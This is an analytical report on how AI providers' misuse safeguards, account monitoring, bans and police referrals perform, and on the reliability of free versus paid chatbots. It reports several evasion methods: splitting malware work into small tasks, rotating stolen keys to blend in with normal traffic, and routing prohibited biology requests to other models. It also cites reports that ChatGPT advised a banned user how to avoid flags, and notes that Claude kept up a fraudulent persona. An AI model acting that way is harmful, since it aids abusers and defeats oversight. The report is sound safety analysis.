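The absence of Fable cases is weaker evidence that the extra safeguards work than it first appears, partly because Fable went on sale only in June and was available for about three of the nine months. If Anthropic had described 30 cases spread evenly over the whole period, about ten would have fallen in those three months. If misuse was also proportional to use, and Fable handled a tenth of Claude's traffic after its release, it would have had about one case on average and a 37% chance of having none. If it handled three-tenths, it would have had about three cases on average and only a 5% chance of having none. Interpreting the absence of cases therefore requires knowing how much people used the model.

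Abusers can adopt a new model quickly if it suits them, as MiniMax did during its distillation campaign. Operators of long-running frauds or hacking campaigns may see no reason to change a system that works, so the late release explains more about those cases than about distillation.

Price is another possible explanation. The operators of the fake dating apps described earlier sent so many messages that even a small difference in price would matter, and flirting does not require the strongest model. They were already choosing a different tool for each job, using a small model from another provider to suggest short replies and a third model to edit pictures. They would probably have avoided an expensive model even if it had no safeguards.

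Differences in detection could push the figures either way. Fable's classifiers block many harmful requests at the start, so an attempt may never grow into an operation worth describing, which would be a success for the safeguards. But an older Opus model takes over flagged requests, so an investigator could reasonably record what follows as misuse of Opus. An abuser skilled enough to get past the classifiers might also escape notice until after August.

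Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, not as a representative sample. Mythos would probably have few cases even if the vetting worked badly, because it has few approved users.

### Zhipu's switch to weaker safeguards

One case gives much better evidence of why an abuser avoided a particular model. The Chinese developer Zhipu wanted to improve the hacking abilities of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it. Its researchers turned public records of software weaknesses into practice challenges and planned to train the model on a leading American model's solutions. According to Anthropic, they first tried Fable, but its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and they eventually gave up.

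Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's top model, and used Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic reports that they switched expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. This is more informative than a difference in case counts, because it identifies people who wanted Fable, failed to get what they needed and chose a substitute for that reason, rather than because of price or release date.

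Fable's safeguards deterred Zhipu from collecting hacking solutions from Fable, but the collection moved to a rival's model. How much the safeguards achieved depends on how good that substitute was. If the rival's model was 90% as useful to Zhipu as Fable would have been, the safeguards reduced the benefit to Zhipu by only 10%. If it was 40% as useful, the reduction was 60%. Anthropic has not estimated this, and as a competitor it is not a neutral judge of the other company's safeguards.

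Part of the displacement was within Anthropic's control, because it still sold Opus 4.6 without Fable's classifiers. The company could add them to the older model or withdraw it, but either step would inconvenience customers who use it for lawful security work.

In a more encouraging case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, with Haiku 4.5. Both are in Anthropic's weakest class of models, and its biology classifiers block this kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the two models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. If so, the safeguards considerably limited the help the researcher got, even though the researcher kept using Claude. The choice of Haiku after Sonnet 4 is consistent with the safeguards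 having led the researcher to weaker models, though someone looking for a cheap model might have made the same choice.

Displacement can also be automatic. The platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude had a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Its developer later routed biology questions to more permissive models from the start, and tested new versions of the software to make sure prohibited questions did not reach Claude. The scientists using the platform might not have noticed a refusal, and the strictest provider's safeguards mattered to them only if the more permissive models gave worse answers.

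### What a convincing study would measure

Counts of cases are a poor guide without the number of users. If a company bans 90 of its nine million free users for fraud and ten of its 100,000 paying users, the free tier has nine times as many cases, but a paying user is ten times as likely to be banned. None of the four companies that changed their terms has published the rate of cases per user on each tier. For Grok, even the number of subscribers is unknown.

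The 4.2% figure from Fontana and colleagues is the closest evidence, but it has no earlier period or free tier for comparison. A random sample of conversations also includes heavy users more often than light ones. Someone who made one abusive picture among 50 ordinary ones would probably either be missing from the sample or look harmless in it.

Tiers may also differ in how well the provider detects misuse. If monitoring finds 80% of the abusers in one tier and 20% in another, eight known abusers in the first imply about ten in total, while four in the second imply about 20. A provider could estimate these detection rates by having testers imitate known kinds of abuse in each tier and recording what share of the attempts it catches. It should also count blocked attempts, to distinguish a tier where abusers try and fail from one they don't target.

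X could answer much of the question about Grok from its existing records. People who already subscribed on 7 January kept the same access when the paywall began, so they form a comparison group for the six days before X announced the technical limits. If, for example, their sexualised requests fell by 40% in those days, fading interest, public pressure or unannounced filters must have caused the drop, rather than the paywall. If requests from all users fell from 200,000 a day to 20,000, a 40% drop would account for a fall to 120,000, and the paywall would account for roughly the remaining 100,000. The estimate would be wrong if subscribers had responded differently to the scandal from other users, but it would be far better than the evidence now available.

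A provider could run a randomised trial on a new product, requiring a payment card from half of new accounts immediately and from the other half after a month, with the same filters for both. Reviewers would then judge a random sample of each account's conversations without knowing which group the account was in. If one account in 1,000 misused the tool without the card requirement, and the requirement halved that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a number that a large provider signs up very quickly.

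Researchers would also have to track the people turned away in the trial. The provider could look for the same devices or phone numbers in its other tiers, and researchers could apply the synthetic-control method to public forums where people ask for abusive material. To trace someone to a rival company, the two companies would have to compare records, which creates the privacy problems that critics of identity checks describe. It would be wrong to leave half of the accounts with a tool that undresses real people in images, so the trial would suit spam, account farming and similar abuse better than the image abuse that made Grok notorious.

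Such a trial could not practically measure changes in very rare misuse. If one account in a million were seeking help with a biological weapon, detecting a drop by half would take about 47 million accounts in each group, and no responsible provider would wait for the result before acting.

Outsiders would need a company's cooperation for most of this work. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok under the part of the Digital Services Act that gives researchers access to public information. X refused, so they collected the conversations through ten of their own accounts and acknowledged that doing so had probably broken X's rules.

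## Whether monitoring catches misuse in time and spares lawful users

Anthropic publishes some enforcement figures without researchers having to request them. Twice a year it reports how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. The 2024 figures are in *Platform Security* (2025), and the later ones are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 editions.

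| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | About 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | About 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold, so an appeal was about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts. The company does not explain the higher success rate or the jump in bans.

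### Why 11% is not the error rate

More than 96% of the bans in early 2026 were not appealed. If all of those were correct, 42,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were mistakes, or about 0.4%. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the company banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true number could fall outside that range, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and may uphold some mistaken bans.

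Bans that nobody appealed were probably right more often than those that were appealed, because someone who farms 1,000 accounts can replace them cheaply and has little reason to appeal. But honest people give up too, especially if they were using a free plan and can switch to a rival. Anthropic's appeals help page says that users must log in with the banned account to reach the form, and that replies are taking longer than normal.

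The total also combines bans for breaking the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so a person who asked for malware counts the same as a student who signed up from an unsupported country. The two earliest reports mention only the usage policy, which may make their totals less comparable with the later ones. Bulk fraud could make up most of the count. According to Stripe, a single user opened 86,000 accounts at one AI company. If all their accounts were banned, about 130 such users would account for all 11.4 million bans.

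Figures from other companies are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists reports of child sexual abuse material and government requests for data, but gives no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes data on moderation and complaints under the Digital Services Act, but only for the European Union. Those figures count warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Anthropic's report under the same law covers only some features of Claude.

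Online platforms in general reverse far more of their decisions, overturning 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe. Many of those decisions removed a single post, though. A company that reverses fewer decisions on appeal may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be reviewing appeals less generously.

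### Why most alarms about rare misuse are false

Even when monitoring is very accurate, most of the people it flags can be innocent. In an invented example, a provider has 50 million accounts, and one in 10,000 seriously misuses the tool. Monitoring catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The table compares this example with account farming, assuming the same accuracy and Stripe's lowest estimate, which is that people abusing offers make up about 7% of sign-ups.

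| | Serious misuse, 1 account in 10,000 | Account farming, 7 accounts in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 5,000 | 3.5 million |
| Abusive accounts flagged | 4,750 | 3.325 million |
| Abusive accounts missed | 250 | 175,000 |
| Lawful accounts flagged | 49,995 | 46,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 98.6% |

Fewer than one in ten flags for serious misuse are correct, because lawful users outnumber abusers by 9,999 to one. If the provider banned every flagged account in both columns, about 97% of all its bans would still be correct. A single error rate for all bans could therefore hide how often bans for serious misuse are wrong.

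If p is the share of accounts that are abusive, d the share of those that monitoring catches, and f the share of lawful accounts it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, f affects this share much more than d does. Catching all 5,000 serious abusers would raise the share of correct flags from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while cutting wrong flags to 0.01% of lawful accounts would raise it from 8.7% to 49%.

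Human review can reduce the number of wrong bans. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the flagged abusers and cleared 95% of the flagged lawful users, the provider would ban 4,275 abusers and 2,500 lawful users, so 63% of its bans would be correct. But it would miss 725 abusers instead of the 250 it would miss without review. If all the flags arrived in one month and each took ten minutes to review, the provider would also need about 60 full-time reviewers, and a free service earns little from most of the users they would review.

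These numbers strengthen the case for responding gently to uncertain flags, since a wrong ban may cut a lawful user off from months of work. Anthropic lets banned users export their data but may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

### How long abuse continued

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, some abusers kept their access for weeks. The data thieves described earlier used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. In spring 2026, someone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the key owners' ordinary traffic. The attacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management service.

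Three weeks is a very long time for an AI-assisted break-in. In another case from the same report, attackers starting with one stolen developer token took full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that banned them the next morning would be too late to help that company, though it could still protect others.

The fake dating apps' instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was presenting the characters to paying users as real people. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character. The apps sent 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic measured. Anthropic does not say when the fraud began, so it may have gone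 on for longer.

Abusers can also split a project into harmless-looking pieces. One attacker used free Claude accounts, spread across 16 one-person organisations, to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the attacker broke the work into small web-development tasks. In a Russian team building software for attack drones, eight of the nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who picked one of the nine at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

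Delay does the most damage when the abuser ends up with a tool that works without the provider. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs a local model on local computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development but did not switch it off. A weapons team in Yemen had also built its own offline simulation tools before Anthropic banned it.

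Anthropic eventually found all of these cases. Abuse it never noticed may have lasted longer, so these cases are a poor guide to the typical delay.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

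O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that staff debated calling the police, but that company leaders decided the case fell below OpenAI's threshold. The Republic described that threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and did not contact the police until after the attack.

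The system had therefore found the user in plenty of time, and the failures came later. OpenAI also had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public and then gave it to the police.

It is unclear whether a police referral would have prevented the attack. Newsday (2026) reported that the attacker already had a history of mental-health contacts with the police. Officers might have taken a warning more seriously because of that history, or they might have lacked grounds to do anything more.

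How OpenAI made its decision is in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. In one complaint, the claim about who made the decision is made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. OpenAI's chief strategy officer called it "absolutely false" that the executive named in the complaints was involved, and said public relations played no part.

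More serious allegations concern the second account. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were exchanges from that account, without describing its sources. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarised the magazine's claims that ChatGPT advised the user on how to avoid another flag, and discussed an attack after first declining to. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered another media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT also gave her advice on weapon accessories. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI failed to recognise a banned user, its model gave answers it should have refused, and its monitoring did not raise an effective alarm the second time.

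OpenAI's chief executive apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW (2026). The province is now suing OpenAI for negligence, as are survivors and witnesses.

In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting returning users, regularly review the thresholds in its automated systems, and give Canadian police a direct contact. OpenAI had already begun asking mental-health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases. It had also relaxed its criteria for referrals, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

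### When a provider should call the police

With a looser threshold, a provider will report more dangerous people and more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning serious violence, and a provider correctly reports 950 of them while wrongly reporting only one in 100,000 of the others. The police would receive about 10,000 mistaken reports, more than ten for every correct one. A mistaken report is harder to put right than a mistaken ban, and could bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or someone in a mental-health crisis.

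OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the company also gave no breakdown. The figure would be much more informative if OpenAI also reported how many cases its reviewers considered and how many referrals police found justified. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include such figures.

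One referral that seems justified concerned a 25-year-old man in Florida, who began confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026 after a break-up. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, says he pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

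The police had evidence beyond the chats, because the woman had saved many harassing and threatening messages from the man. This evidence mattered because people do not always tell a chatbot the truth. The man had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. It is unclear when OpenAI contacted the FBI, so the two months could reflect slow detection, a slow investigation or both.

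Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The charge does not prove that she meant to act on them.

For now, companies largely set their own thresholds. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A legal duty to report could stop a company from staying silent to protect its image. But if the law punished only missed threats, companies would have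 a strong reason to report every doubtful case, and the police might struggle to find the serious ones.

Police referrals also do nothing about answers a user has already received. On 14 April, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave extensive advice during a conversation of about 20 minutes before it stopped cooperating. This was a single test, but it took place after OpenAI had promised improvements. Because the account was new, the monitoring had no earlier activity to review.

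In October, OpenAI announced tighter limits on ChatGPT's answers. The chatbot will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is also working on withholding practical information about weapons from users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. These limits do not depend on spotting the rare dangerous user, but historians, journalists and teenagers with innocent questions will get less help.

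### What monitoring catches and what it misses

Monitoring is most reliable for material that has already been identified. Anthropic calculates a short code, called a hash, from each image uploaded to its own services and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse images. This method produced 12,614 of its 15,079 reports of such abuse in the first half of 2026. A classifier for new images produced another 2,018.

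Openly dangerous requests are also fairly easy to catch, and catching one can expose a much larger operation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through the platform for virologists in unsupported countries. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide its users' conversations, but the classifier still checked each request as it arrived. The block led investigators to the whole platform.

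Shared logins, payment cards and servers can reveal large pools of fake accounts. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt the kind of accounts that the dating-app studio used. But operators can return after their accounts are caught, as the people behind the virology platform did within days.

Monitoring is much weaker when the same words could serve a good or a bad purpose. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to new medicines or new poisons. Claude's biology classifier largely did not intervene because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users. Knowing who the users are is not enough to identify misuse either.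 When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A provider can also miss a plan because it has only part of the evidence. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that abusers often combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. Sharing information between providers helps, but usually only after one of them becomes suspicious.

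Account-level monitoring can do little to stop someone who needs only one answer. The reseller's customer who wanted an orthopoxvirus grant application got a full draft in about an hour, probably before the account looked suspicious. Only a refusal or a filter that works before the model answers could have prevented that, and neither did, because the application proposed weakening the virus.

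## How reliable free, trial and resold access is for ordinary users

Most people on free plans never ask for anything dangerous. Their main risks are believing a wrong answer or losing access to the tool halfway through a task. Both risks may be greater than for paying customers, because free use costs the provider money and the provider has several ways to spend less on each answer.

### How a free answer can be worse

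A smaller model needs less computing, so a provider may use one for some or all free answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users who reached their limit moved to a smaller, weaker version, GPT-5 mini, until the limit reset. If the main model gets 4% of a user's questions wrong and this quota fallback gets 12% wrong, someone who asks 10 questions before the switch and 20 after it gets a wrong answer about 9% of the time. For someone who stops at 10 questions, the rate is still 4%, so the fallback mostly affects heavy users. It should matter less in ordinary ChatGPT use now that OpenAI has removed the fixed cap on free text messages.

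Providers can also save computing time by limiting reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can allow fewer steps on a free plan. Two people using a model with the same name may therefore get answers of different quality.

Free users have little control over which model they get. A developer who pays for an API can often choose a dated version of a model and keep it for months, while a free app runs whatever the company currently supplies. In 2025, for example, many people got a GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, without asking for it. In late 2026, OpenAI's pages gave conflicting information about which model free users were getting.

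Interruptions are harder to compare because the available studies measure wrong answers. Anthropic's free allowance varies with demand, so a student may get fewer messages on a busy evening before an exam. Paying helps only partly, since Anthropic does not guarantee subscribers uninterrupted service.

These problems are worse for people new to chatbots, who may not know which model is answering or notice when it changes, and may mistake a fluent answer for a correct one.

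### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Quotas on conversation length can also make a tool more reliable. In February 2023 Microsoft previewed a chatbot in its Bing search engine that produced hostile or bizarre messages in long conversations, including declarations of love to a New York Times reporter. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one strange exchange can affect everything that follows.

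On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After five turns, users had to start a new conversation. Microsoft said most people found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it raised them further over the following months.

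The limit worked for that particular fault because starting over removed the text that was misleading the model. It could not prevent a false statement in the first answer, and it inconvenienced anyone whose task needed a long exchange. Bing's users started a new conversation with the same model, whereas a quota fallback continues the same long conversation with a weaker model.

### Tests of free and paid versions

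Several medical studies have put the same questions to free and paid chatbots. Koç, Ataş and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, used 197 multiple-choice questions written by two specialists. They asked each question three times and gave credit only if the model was right every time. *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education* used 100 questions from a training exam for surgeons. Two other studies used questions closer to what patients ask. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* rated 90 answers, and *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* used one question about a rare autoimmune disease of the nervous system.

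| Test | Free version | Paid version | Free result | Paid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep medicine exam, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% correct | 95.9% correct |
| Plastic surgery exam, December 2025 or later | GPT‑5.2 | GPT‑5.2 Pro | 84.8% correct | 87.0% correct |
| Cancer questions in Spanish | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 44.0% for telling patients what to do | 22.7% for telling patients what to do |
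| Rare-disease question, models of early 2025 | Four chatbots, including DeepSeek and Copilot | Six chatbots, including Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 | Median quality score of 33 | Median quality score of 42 |

The Gemini comparison is the strongest evidence that paying helps. The free model, Flash, missed 23 of the 197 questions, while the paid model, Pro, missed eight. The 8.6-point advantage that Koç and colleagues reported for paid ChatGPT is weak evidence for subscribing, because they treated GPT-3.5 as the free version and the newer GPT-4o as the paid one. By the summer of 2025, GPT-4o was already the default for free users.

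Their results also suggest that which free tool people use matters more than whether they pay. The free DeepSeek V3 got 91.4% of the questions right, two points behind GPT-4o, while the free Llama 3 got 68.5%. The 23-point gap between the two free tools is three times the gap between the Gemini versions. *Multi-model comparison of artificial intelligence responses to caregiver-oriented pediatric dental scenarios* reached a similar conclusion about questions from parents and other carers. The free tools did worse on average because of particular versions, not because all of them were weak.

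On the plastic surgery exam, the difference between the GPT-5.2 versions was small enough to be chance, and the free version gave more consistent answers when asked again. In the Spanish study, paid chatbots wrote longer answers of about the same quality, and paid ChatGPT was worse at telling patients what to do next. In the rare-disease study, the paid group did clearly better, but the two groups contained different companies' products, so price may not be the reason.

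Exam scores also overstate how well both tiers would answer ordinary users' questions. Exam questions include all the relevant details and list the right answer among the options, while a worried parent may leave out the symptom that matters.

### Paid search tools that were wrong more often

A better tool can give more wrong answers if it attempts more questions. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reported on tests that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran that February. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked eight search chatbots to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found the original article in its first three results for every excerpt.

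In a test of 1,600 queries, chatbots answered more than 60% incorrectly. Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, were right more often than the free Perplexity and Grok 2. The paid versions were also wrong more often, mainly because they seldom declined to answer. Grok 3 answered 94% of its queries incorrectly, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages.

Whether that makes the paid tool worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In a hypothetical example, a free tool answers 100 of 200 queries correctly and 60 incorrectly, and declines 40. The paid tool answers 115 correctly and 80 incorrectly, and declines five. Upgrading brings 15 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good. A student who checks every link could easily benefit from upgrading, but someone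 who copies the citations straight into an essay probably would not.

The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use chatbots to trace excerpts. Grok 2 and Grok 3 are also different generations of model, so they differ in more than price. All the tools the Tow Center tested are now old, but its way of counting is still useful, because a test that recorded only correct answers would have made both paid tools look simply better.

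### News questions and the importance of search

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of free assistants, did not include paid ones. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran it with public broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 common news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

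At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, including missing links and sources that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31%. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had the worst overall result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, nearly all of them involving sourcing. It did best on factual accuracy, with significant errors in about 14% of answers, against 20% for ChatGPT. Gemini was therefore a poor choice that summer for readers who wanted to check claims, though it might have been a better one for those who never opened the links.

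The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have affected the sourcing results. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, although the later round used only free versions. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

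A newer test had much better results. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published between 9 and 22 February 2026, usually within a day of publication.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
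| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Google's lighter model, Flash, slightly outperformed Pro, perhaps partly because Suzgun and colleagues used Flash to write the questions. A larger model may also have less of an advantage here because more than 70% of the mistakes came from finding the wrong article or none at all, and few came from misreading the right one. With search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Limiting searches on a free plan could therefore harm news answers more than using a smaller model would.

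The figures are also a best case because the questions were multiple choice. In a one-day check without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. All six models did worst in Hindi, at 79% on average, often because they relied on English sources that gave different details.

They also tested through APIs, and an app can behave differently. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat app with the API on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Without search, the app was less accurate than the API. With search, the app scored 84.4% and the API 80.6%, both lower than without search. A free user can't assume that a model's published score applies to the app on their phone.

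The error rate rises again on harder questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

### Health advice in real conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses real conversations, whereas most health studies use invented patients. The data are the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan from December 2022 to February 2026, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another company's model, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less.

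Between 21% and 26% of the conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, and more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one such conversation. In one of these, ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. In another, it gave a pregnant woman specific doses of medication without suggesting that she consult anyone.

GPT-5 mini, the model that free users got after reaching their limit, had a high-risk rate of 30–41% across the four countries, compared with 19–24% for the full GPT-5. That fits the worry that free users get worse answers after the switch, but people who ended up with the mini model were not a random group. The researchers also left out conversations that involved more than one model, so they did not measure what happens when ChatGPT switches partway through.

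The scoring method may exaggerate the gap too, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a high-risk answer. If each answer had a 5% chance of being high-risk, 19% of conversations with four answers would be high-risk, and 34% of those with eight. Conversation length alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two models.

The high-risk rate in these conversations was higher with newer models. It rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in every country, for example from 10.9% to 28.9% in India. Among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep people talking for longer. The rate fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though this is based on few conversations.

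In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) also found no general improvement. They gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 descriptions of patients, ten times each, and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or none. The most accurate, at 74%, was o1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering. This suggests that cutting reasoning time on a free plan could affect accuracy as much as using a smaller model.

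Some of the evidence on newer models is encouraging. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots in simulated mental-health conversations and found less worrying behaviour in newer versions, except for Grok. OpenAI reports that Luna, its free model in mid-2026, makes far fewer factual mistakes than an earlier model. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the more discouraging evidence, because a model can get more facts right and still fail to tell someone to see a doctor.

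Differences between companies' models can be as large as those between one company's own models. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged answers to 222 questions from patients and found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. Only Llama's differences from Claude and Gemini were statistically significant.

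### When another model gives the answer

These comparisons help a user only if the model is the one advertised. Okta warns that a reseller may advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one. Resellers have an incentive to do this because they keep the difference in cost and most customers can't tell. Service can also stop without warning when the provider bans the accounts the reseller relies on. One seller charged $40 for an account on an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial.

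A buyer could test for model substitution, but might need many questions to detect it. Suppose a reseller advertises Gemini 2.5 Pro but sends every request to Flash. Based on the two models' scores on the sleep medicine exam, a buyer who knew Pro's usual score would need about 60 exam questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the switch. If the reseller sent only one request in ten to Flash, the buyer would need more than 4,000 questions for the same chance.

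A developer can also substitute another company's model for its own. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers with Claude. Most of the Moonshot requests that Anthropic described went to Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models, so these customers may have received better answers than they expected. But a business that chose Moonshot's Kimi model after testing it might have been testing Claude, and its results could have changed suddenly when Anthropic banned the accounts.

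The customers also lost control of their data. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had shared what looked like Kimi internal code and working passwords from several companies. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out people using its models through certain programming tools and forwarded some of their requests. One of these users was analysing a technology company's confidential plans for an AI programme. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had responded publicly as of September 2026, so this account rests on Anthropic's records.

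### What free users give in return

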